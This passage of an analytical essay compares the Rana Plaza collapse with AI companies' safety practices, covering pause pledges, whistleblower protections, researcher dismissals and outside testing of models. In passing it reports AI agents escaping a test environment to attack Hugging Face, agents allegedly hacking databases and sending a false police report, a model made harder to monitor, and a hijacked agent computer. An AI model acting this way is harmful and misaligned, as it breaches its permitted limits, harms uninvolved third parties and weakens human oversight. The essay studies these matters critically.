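2. The pause hands the lead to rivals who are less careful.
3. The careful company should therefore continue.

The first premise is true, but a pause can reduce a danger without ending it. If three companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 4.0 per cent. That benefit would disappear only if the pause made the other two more reckless, raising each one's chance to about 3 per cent.

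This calculation suits accidents with a company's own models. OpenAI's agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face in July if OpenAI had stopped its tests, whatever its rivals were doing. Misuse is different because criminals can switch to another company's model. Once a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a lone pause does little to stop them. The premise is much stronger for misuse than for accidents, but Anthropic used it to justify dropping its promise to pause in both cases.

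Some evidence supports the second premise. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. Anthropic didn't lose out entirely, because its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

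A company can also lose a contract without losing the technical lead, and if it does lose the lead, the effect on safety depends on who takes over. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an average score of 2.66 out of 4.3, and OpenAI 2.28. If these scores are a reasonable measure of safety, handing the lead to OpenAI would make fairly little difference, but handing it to xAI, which scored 0.65, would be a good deal worse.

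The length of the pause also matters. A company that paused indefinitely would probably lose its lead, but OpenAI delayed Astra by some weeks in August and was still one of the leading companies afterwards. Anthropic dropped its promise because it feared a future situation in which a careful company stops while careless ones race past. It acknowledged in February that this situation "has not yet arisen".

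Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if continuing leaves the rivals' behaviour roughly unchanged. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. A careful company that continues may therefore contribute to the carelessness among its rivals that it uses to justify continuing.

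Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that they had spent years stalling regulation instead of pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is less sure what a company should do in the middle of a race, but he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who builds superintelligence on the grounds that others would do it less safely has a duty to do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*".

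### The November statement and the six-week delay

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement mentions the pause commitments Anthropic dropped in February.

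The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is correct, but the word "quietly" is unfair because the company published the new policy with a long explanation. The signatories include Soares and Tegmark, but also a co-founder of xAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims can't all want Anthropic to pause, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for the old policy.

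Anthropic went public the next day and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It doesn't seem to have answered the statement point by point. In September, replying to a researcher who had resigned, it had said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The index's grades support the comparison with other companies, but they don't show that Anthropic is safe, which is what the statement disputed.

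Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to develop stronger protections, including against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Neither promise to delay in the February policy clearly required the six-week delay.

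The delay complicates the argument about rivals, because the company that said it couldn't commit to pausing alone has now voluntarily held back a model. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, that the size of the danger depends largely on what developers and governments decide to do. If so, one developer's restraint has some value even when others don't copy it.

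It is a limited test, though. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. That is much less than stopping their development. It's also too early to know whether rivals will use the six weeks to get ahead. And a voluntary delay is easier to cut short than a promised one, which is why people wanted the promise.

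### Late orders and late models

A garment factory owner in Savar could have made the same argument about rivals. If he closed for a week to have the pillars checked, the buyer might give the order to another factory, perhaps in a worse building. Something similar happened after the collapse, when a brand replaced its lost orders through a Pakistani supplier that had failed its inspections of working conditions.

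In one respect, AI companies have a better excuse for continuing than the factory owners had. Closing Rana Plaza would have saved the people inside it, regardless of what other factories did. An AI company that pauses can prevent accidents with its own models, but the public would still face the dangers of other companies' models.

In other ways, the AI companies' excuse is worse than the factory owners'. Many owners had little profit to lose and no say over the buyer's deadline, while Anthropic had set its own launch date and had just raised $81 billion when it delayed its model. A Bangladeshi factory owner also had thousands of competitors, too many to ask them all to wait. There are few enough leading AI companies that each could ask the others what they would do if it stopped.

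## Refusing to work and speaking out

When managers don't stop dangerous work, the people doing it may still be free to *refuse* work they believe is dangerous. They may also be free to *object*, by telling the organisation about the danger through a supervisor, a union or a committee, or to *tell outsiders*, by going to a regulator, a journalist or the public. People can have any of these freedoms only in law or only in practice.

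### What the Rana Plaza workers could do

Bangladesh's Labour Act of 2006 let government inspectors close a dangerous building but gave workers no clear right to stay out of one. It required a worker who found a building dangerous to inform the employer in writing. If the employer did nothing for three days and somebody then got hurt, the employer owed double compensation. For a letter written on 23 April 2013, the three days would have ended on 26 April, two days after Rana Plaza collapsed.

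Workers could not easily have refused together either. A legal strike required a recognised union, a vote and at least a week's notice, and none of the five factories had a union. To register one, organisers had to sign up 30 per cent of the workforce, and until July 2013 the government passed their names to the employer. Two years after the collapse, fewer than one in ten garment factories had a union, according to Human Rights Watch.

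Human Rights Watch argued that the workers could have refused to go in if they had had a union. That is plausible, because staff on two floors got Tuesday afternoon off just by showing reluctance. By Wednesday the managers had made it harder to refuse, with the threats over pay and the time cards.

The minimum wage was 3,000 taka a month, about $38. About a third of the people known to have been in the building died, so if a worker thought there was a 2 per cent chance of collapse, going in meant about a one in 160 chance of dying. In purely financial terms, taking that risk to keep a month's pay makes sense only for someone who values her life at less than about 13 years' wages. Hardly anyone values their life that low, but a family without savings can't easily go without a month's pay, and managers had told many workers there was no risk.

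The workers had the most success when they told outsiders. They phoned the reporter Jabed Mustafa and helped him get a photograph. No law protected them, but a phone call was quick and hard to trace. However, his story came out too late for anyone to act on it.

### The right to refuse after the collapse

The Accord that brands and unions signed in May 2013 required the brands to make their suppliers respect a worker's right to refuse work that she had "reasonable justification to believe is unsafe". This right specifically included refusing to enter a building or stay inside it, and the factory could not punish her or dock her pay for using it.

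The wording sensibly allows for false alarms. A worker needs only a good reason to believe she is in danger, so nobody can judge her refusal by whether the building later fell. Three cracked pillars and an engineer's advice would easily have met that standard. Another clause required factories to keep paying workers for up to six months during a closure for safety repairs.

This right, however, comes from a contract between brands and unions, so it covers only workers at factories that supply at least one of those brands. Those workers can complain through the same organisation that inspects the factories.

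There is little evidence that workers have used the right against a manager's orders, and there seems to be no published count of refusals. Workers rushed out of several factories after the November 2025 earthquake, but that does not show they would stay out if a manager ordered them back. The right may have deterred managers from giving such orders, so that workers have not needed to use it. Workers may also not know about the right, or not trust it. Human Rights Watch found in 2015 that managers were still threatening and sometimes beating union organisers, so distrust is a serious possibility.

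### Refusing on other people's behalf

American workers also have a limited right to refuse dangerous work. In 1974 two maintenance men at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor, because a colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government could protect workers who refuse a task when they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get an inspector.

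That right covers only danger to the person refusing. A researcher who thinks a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers is in no special danger herself, so the right doesn't protect her if she refuses to work on it.

In practice, an AI researcher can refuse to work much more easily than a garment worker could. AI researchers are well paid, California generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, and rival companies are eager to hire them. They can also put great pressure on a company by acting together. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors brought him back and resigned.

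The staff used that power to reverse the decision of the only body that could overrule the chief executive. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, which the crisis had put in doubt. The episode shows that AI staff can stop a company if nearly all of them want to. Safety warnings rarely unite them like that, and if one person refuses alone, a colleague will usually take over the work.

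### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, leaving OpenAI could cost employees a great deal of money. In May that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their *vested equity*, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned, and some had only seven days to decide.

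Equity made up a large part of many employees' pay. OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, so staff could normally sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale, and OpenAI could exclude people from those sales. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring, declined to sign. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

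A threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. Nobody can know how many former employees held back a warning because of the agreement, since its terms also barred them from explaining why.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained terms like OpenAI's, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns. It later pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

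### Leike's resignation and the right to warn

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the first Vox article. His line about "shiny products" was a weak warning, but he also wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time and had finally reached a breaking point. So one of the company's most senior safety people had objected internally, thought his objections had failed, and told the public only as he left. He joined Anthropic later that month.

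In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," they wrote (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also wrote that without government oversight of these companies, staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

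The letter asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no taking away of equity for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can criticise in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after the other routes have failed

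The signatories mainly argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about weren't illegal. For instance, OpenAI broke no law by fitting the tests of GPT-4o into a week, so a tester who told a newspaper about it could not count on those laws for protection.

Companies have the strongest case against the last request. An employee who publishes details of how a model finds security flaws may help criminals, and she would be deciding for herself that the other routes had failed. But the request is reasonable if the independent body exists, because she could take the details there first instead of having to choose between her managers and the newspapers.

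### What the rules protect now

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy includes an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. The Future of Life Institute noted the following summer that no other leading AI company had published its full policy, and that OpenAI had done so only after the reports about its exit agreements.

California then put some of these protections into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. A federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties.

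| Text | Who may speak | About what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 letter (a request) | Current and former staff | Any concern about risk | The board, regulators or an expert body, then the public if those fail |
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
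| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a danger. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

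This would cover someone who finds that a model can help make a biological weapon. It would probably not have covered the GPT-4o testers, who complained about haste rather than a known danger. It also does not cover most engineers, outside testers, or anyone who talks to a journalist.

The protection for reporting breaches of the law may prove more useful, because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A tester who sees her company skip a test it has promised can report that without proving that lives are at risk. But when a company drops a promise from its framework, its staff can no longer report it for breaking that promise. OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes to their frameworks therefore narrowed what a whistleblower can safely report.

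Congress doesn't appear to have passed the federal bill. Interest in AI laws of all kinds rose in September 2026, when a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) says the post drew more than 100 million views within days, and that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same bill.

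Coxon's warning, like Leike's statement, was a general forecast that reached the public only once he was leaving. Its success is a little discouraging for anyone with a narrower finding, because a warning that everybody might die gets much more attention than one about a missing test, even though the missing test is easier to check and fix.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

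A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the testing nonprofit, while it investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said on X that OpenAI had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along, and he made every effort to follow them.

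Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang opened a sensitive email by accident. An executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting, and the IT department hadn't removed it when she asked them to after she no longer needed it. She says she told the executive within minutes of opening the email.

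OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In a letter to Altman on 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt was an outside investigator of the breach who had criticised Astra's design. The researchers say that they never shared confidential information outside the company.

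Disappearing messages look suspicious because they can hide a leak, but many people who handle sensitive material use them so that nobody can read old messages on a stolen phone. They also erase evidence that would clear an innocent person. OpenAI had another reason to be suspicious, because somebody had told The Information about a new design that was harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the article undermined their own work on the subject.

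Both accounts could be mostly true. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on secrets but no clear rules for an investigation in which staff were supposed to talk to outsiders every day. If so, the three could have broken the policy while doing what their managers expected. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because her requests to the IT department ought to be on file. For the other two, it would help to see the written rules and what the managers had approved.

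SB 53 probably wouldn't protect them, even if their own account is entirely accurate. All three worked on safety and may well have been the kind of employee the law covers, but it doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. The law treats telling a manager or a prosecutor as the normal way to raise a danger. But AI safety staff do much of their work with outside researchers, who are often the only other people able to understand a finding.

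The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whoever is right. The letter says that if normal conduct from the month before is now a reason for sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI could reduce that effect with little effort by publishing rules on how staff may work with outside groups, as the three asked it to do. Colleagues may also remember that the company had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who opposed adult mode, over alleged misconduct. Two disputed cases don't establish a pattern, but employees deciding whether to speak up have little other evidence to consider.

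### Pacing the Frontier

The largest collective statement by AI staff came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The total later reached 1,171. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among them, about a third.

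The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. It calls for the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It also says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

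In 2024, no current OpenAI employee signed the right-to-warn letter by name. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed this one. Their signatures made it safe for junior staff to sign, so the number of names is poor evidence of dissent. Signing didn't require anyone to accuse an employer, and the signatories didn't ask their companies to stop any particular work or say they would refuse to do it.

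The statement is much better evidence about production pressure. More than a thousand people, some of them senior enough to influence launch dates, agreed that competition prevents their companies from slowing down on their own, whereas factory owners in Savar never said publicly that competition made it hard to close a dangerous building. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he'd like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

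### Who is in danger and who can see it

The garment workers were themselves in danger from the building, so a worker who stayed outside saved her own life whatever the others did. She could also judge the evidence to some extent, because the cracks were visible and a reporter could photograph them.

Most of the people exposed to an AI launch don't work for the company. The agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Four advocacy groups sued five AI developers in November. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court has ruled on the complaint. None of these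 organisations had agreed to take part in a test or had a chance to refuse.

They also couldn't have known about the danger in advance. Outsiders learn about a model's test results when the company publishes them, usually on the day of the launch. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected that Astra was harder to monitor, but its letter came six days after the launch, when customers were already using the model. Readers can't check the published results the way Mustafa could check a pillar, so they have to trust the company's description or find someone who has worked with the model.

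This makes refusing less valuable, and telling outsiders more valuable, in an AI company than in Savar. An engineer who quietly declines to work on a dangerous model protects nobody if a colleague finishes the job, and the public never hears that she declined. If she tells a regulator what the tests found, people outside at least have a chance to respond. The garment workers got word out within two hours, with no legal protection, because anyone could understand a photograph of a crack. An AI employee has more legal protection and far more money, but what she knows is usually confidential, and she may need an outside expert to help her judge whether it points to a real danger.

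## Inspection by outsiders

An outside inspector can easily become one more person whose advice the owner ignores. To prevent this, inspectors need access to the building or the model and enough time to examine it. The people they inspect must not be able to choose, pay or dismiss them. The results must be published so that the people in danger learn them, and anyone who ignores the findings must face consequences.

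Khan, the engineer at Rana Plaza, had access to the pillars, and he told a television station what he had advised. But Rana had reportedly called him in, and could ignore him without consequence until the building fell. The inspectors responsible for the factories in earlier years were even less useful.

### Licences renewed from a desk

Government inspectors had to visit a factory before licensing it. In June 2013 the labour ministry suspended seven inspectors because its preliminary investigation found they had never visited the five factories at Rana Plaza. Vatican Radio's *Bangladesh says 7 inspectors failed to check doomed factories* (2013) quotes an official as saying that they had renewed the licences "sitting at their desks". Three of the seven had also helped renew the licence of Tazreen Fashions, the factory that caught fire the previous November. Refusing a licence would not necessarily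 have closed a factory, since Ether Tex had kept operating without one since 2008.

There were too few inspectors to visit every factory regularly, but they could have visited all the garment factories in about three months. The country had 50 inspectors for more than 240,000 factories, or about 4,800 each. At one visit per inspector every working day, a full round would have taken 19 years. Only 3,500 of those were garment factories, or 70 per inspector. It would have made sense to start with them, because they had the worst recent record of fires and collapses.

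A labour inspector could have noticed that thousands of people were sewing in a building that the municipality had approved for shops, though the inspector probably couldn't have judged whether the pillars were safe.

### What the social audits covered

Foreign brands also used *social audits*, in which a private firm visits a factory and compares its working conditions with a buyer's code of conduct. The factory or one of its customers pays for the audit. New Wave Style and Phantom Apparels had both been audited under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a platform for retailers, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *BSCI 10th Anniversary Shame over Rana Plaza*. Neither audit detected the illegal construction.

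The German firm TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom Apparels in June 2012, ten months before the collapse, according to OECD Watch, which tracks complaints against multinational companies. TÜV's auditors described the building's construction quality as good. The firm has since argued that nobody asked it to inspect the structure. *More for show than safety*, by ECCHR, a European legal group that took up the case, asks why the auditors then commented on the construction at all.

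TÜV is probably right about its contract, since BSCI has reportedly admitted that its audits did not cover building safety. But a buyer in Germany who read that the construction was good would have assumed that somebody had checked it. ECCHR also says the auditors should have challenged the lack of a valid building permit. Rana did have a permit for ten storeys, though, and an auditor would have needed to know that the municipality had no power to grant it.

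ECCHR and others filed a complaint against TÜV in 2016 under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation by the German government ended two years later without a settlement. TÜV broke off the talks while the final text was being drafted, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*, whose two authors work for groups that brought the complaint. The mediators recommended further talks on whether factory owners should pay for audits and how open the reports should be.

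The buyers decided what the auditors looked at. The Canadian retailer Loblaw sold clothes made by New Wave and hired Bureau Veritas to audit the supplier in 2011 and 2012. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) explains that Loblaw could have ordered a structural check but chose a basic audit. The auditors still noted that a seventh storey was under construction, and photographed floors that jutted out over the original six-storey building. They also reported 30 breaches of Loblaw's code, including New Wave's failure to produce a business licence, but Loblaw followed up none of them.

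These auditors had therefore seen some of the danger and told a company that could have cancelled its orders. Victims of the collapse sued Loblaw in Ontario, but a judge dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that the company had no responsibility for New Wave's workers and no control over their employer. Doorey finds this hard to reconcile with the code, since a code for suppliers makes sense only if the buyer has some influence over them. He has a point, but a judge deciding who owes damages may reasonably require more control than a retailer publicly claims to have.

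The brands had ample warning that buildings could collapse. A sweater factory in Savar collapsed in 2005, killing at least 64 people, and a building in Dhaka collapsed the next year, killing 22. Yet the brands' audit checklists never included structural integrity, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *The Lesson of Rana Plaza*.

### How the Accord works

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) avoids most of these faults. It works like this:

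1. Brands and unions sign a binding contract. Forty brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions signed at first, and by July 2015 there were 220 brands, according to the International Accord, the body that now runs the programme. The brands pay for it in proportion to how much they make in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.
2. A committee appoints a chief inspector. Brands and unions have three seats each, and the International Labour Organization provides a neutral chair. The inspector can't work for a brand, a union or a factory at the same time. The committee may not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publishing of reports, unless there is clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
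3. The inspector's engineers examine the factory. Within two weeks they send a report to its managers, its safety committee, the workers' representatives and the brands.
4. The inspector publishes the report within six weeks, together with the plan for repairs, and later names any factory that is slow to carry them out.
5. If the engineers find a severe and imminent danger, they tell the managers, the workers' representatives and the unions immediately. They can't order people out themselves, so they ask a government review panel for an evacuation order.
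6. If the factory refuses the repairs, each brand that buys from it must warn it and eventually stop buying.

The sixth step gives owners a strong reason to comply, because an owner who ignores the Accord's engineers can expect to lose most of his customers. Ignoring Khan meant risking a collapse that the owner thought unlikely. The RMG Sustainability Council, which now does the inspecting, sends warnings in three stages. The factory has five days to respond to the first letter, and the third stage can end its business with the brands. Owners have also lost this business for faking concrete strength tests or refusing to evacuate temporarily, according to WikiRate's list of grounds. By about 2019, 133 factories had become ineligible to supply Accord brands, Just Style reported.

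Unions can hold the brands to their side of the contract too. A dispute goes to the committee, which has 21 days to decide, and then to binding arbitration if either side appeals. Courts in the brand's home country can enforce the result. Unions brought two such cases in 2016 and settled both. In one settlement, a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

Evacuation is the weakest step, because it depends on the government. In Chittagong, the engineers found that the concrete columns of the Newtech Apparels factory were "severely over-stressed", according to BBN's *Accord identifies “critical findings” on Newtech Apparels* (2014). Such a finding means the building is unsafe to occupy, but the engineers still had to go through the review panel. At one point the Accord had recommended closing 31 factories in 14 buildings. Nineteen shut, while the panel let seven operate in part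 and five in full, according to The Daily Star's *19 garment factories shut by Accord*.

Panel members visited those 12 factories, and the owners made immediate corrections before work resumed. This was much closer to a proper second opinion than anything that happened at Rana Plaza, although the government that appointed the panel badly needed garment exports, which put the panel under some pressure to approve the factories.

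### Results and objections

By April 2017, the engineers had identified 32 buildings with flaws severe enough to risk catastrophic failure, and owners had closed or renovated all of them, according to Clean Clothes Campaign (2017). Nobody can know how many of the 32 would have collapsed. Several thousand people can work in one of these buildings, so preventing even one collapse would justify many inspections.

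The International Accord's current agreement, the Bangladesh Safety Agreement, covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers at the end of September 2026. On average, the factories had fixed 81 per cent of the hazards found.

The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives the numbers behind a similar average three months earlier. Inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards at the factories then covered and had confirmed repairs to 81 per cent of them, leaving about 30,000. Owners said they had dealt with some 11,000 of those, but inspectors hadn't checked yet. Follow-up visits turned up more than 60,000 of the recorded hazards, so the backlog isn't all left over from 2013. In an average of this kind, a small electrical fault also counts as much as a weak column, which is presumably why the council started reporting separately on the most dangerous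 kinds of hazard this year.

Critics thought progress was far too slow in the early years. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly (2015), in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, a New York University study, found that only eight factories had passed a final inspection after 3,425 inspections. People often quote this as eight out of 3,425 Accord factories, which is wrong. The inspections came from three programmes and may have overlapped. Two of the eight factories belonged to the Accord, which had inspected 1,590, and six to the Alliance, a rival programme of North American brands. (The study also gives eight out of 3,425 as 0.002 per cent. It is 0.2 per cent.)

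Only two of 1,590 factories had passed, which is a terrible figure, but passing meant completing every item on the repair plan, so a factory missing one fire door had not passed. By April 2017, factories had corrected 79 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. The study's more worrying finding is that repairs were delayed because brands thought their suppliers should pay for them, at an average cost the Alliance put at $250,000 to $350,000 per factory. The 2013 text requires brands to agree terms that make the repairs affordable, but lets them choose how.

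The study also estimated that the two programmes reached only 27 per cent of export factories and 45 per cent of garment workers. Anner and Bair (2016), in *The Bulk of the Iceberg*, showed that the study's list of working factories was badly out of date. It still included all five Rana Plaza factories more than two years after the building collapsed. By Anner and Bair's count, the two programmes covered 71 per cent of workers, or 89 per cent with the government's own inspections. Their count is much more convincing, but *Rana Plaza 10 Years On*, from the London human rights institute IHRB, still used the estimate of 27 per cent of factories.

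Anner and Bair estimated that informal subcontractors employ less than 2 per cent of export workers. Even if the share is that small, those workers may be in the most danger because inspectors don't know their factories exist. A fire in October 2025 killed 16 people locked inside a textile factory with no fire safety clearance. The factory was reportedly outside the Accord, according to IHRB's *Garment worker tragedies* (2025).

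The newest objection comes from the Accord's own supporters and concerns independence. In 2018 some factory owners attacked the programme, and the government threatened to shut it down. The brands and unions agreed to hand the daily work to the RMG Sustainability Council, whose board includes factory owners. Clean Clothes Campaign, Maquila Solidarity Network and Worker Rights Consortium's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025) argues that the owners' power over the council is putting workers' lives at risk. The steady 81 per cent doesn't settle this, because a council that was too lenient could report good progress by accepting poor repairs.

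### Outside tests of AI models

No outside body has the access to AI companies that the Accord's engineers have to factories. The nearest equivalents are private testers such as METR, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and two laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act.

| Inspection | Access | Independence | Publication | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Every factory that supplies a member brand | Brands and unions jointly appoint the inspector | Within six weeks | Loss of customers |
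| METR | What each company agrees to | Takes no payment for its tests | Usually, sometimes after the company's review | None |
| Government institutes | What each company agrees to | Public employees | Selective | None by law |
| SB 53 | None for outsiders | The company assesses itself | A framework, and a report with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand it | The Commission or experts it appoints | Limited | Large fines, restriction or withdrawal |

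METR is financially independent of the companies, but it depends on them for access. A company can give testers too little time, as happened with OpenAI's o3, and can decide how much of a model's reasoning they see and whether they get a version without safeguards. It may also control what they publish. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because METR had received confidential information. In October 2026, METR published a review that described gaps in how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally.

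Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models by agreement with the companies. They can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private groups lack. In 2025 the American centre found a way to take over the computer that ChatGPT's agent was using, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

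Outside inspection worked as it should in that case, but the case was easy. The flaw was specific and the repair was cheap, so the company had good reason to cooperate. It is much less clear what a company would do if an institute found a danger that only months of delay could remove. Like Khan, the institute would have no power to enforce its advice, however sound.

### SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take an enormous amount of computing to train. With each new model, these developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outsiders took part in it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using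 their models internally. The law protects some whistleblowers and holds these developers to their own safety frameworks.

None of this requires an outsider to examine anything. Lawmakers removed a plan for yearly independent audits before they passed the bill, and a company can comply by stating that no outsider was involved. Much like the inspectors who renewed licences at their desks, the state official who receives the summaries sees only what the company sends him. The law gives him no right to inspect the model, though, so he isn't neglecting his duty.

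The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also tiny for these companies. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November. The law is useful mainly because it makes a company's published promises enforceable, and the bad publicity from a prosecution might well hurt more than the fine.

The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk*, one that could affect society on a large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can do the testing itself, but an official code of practice also calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Most leading companies signed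 the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

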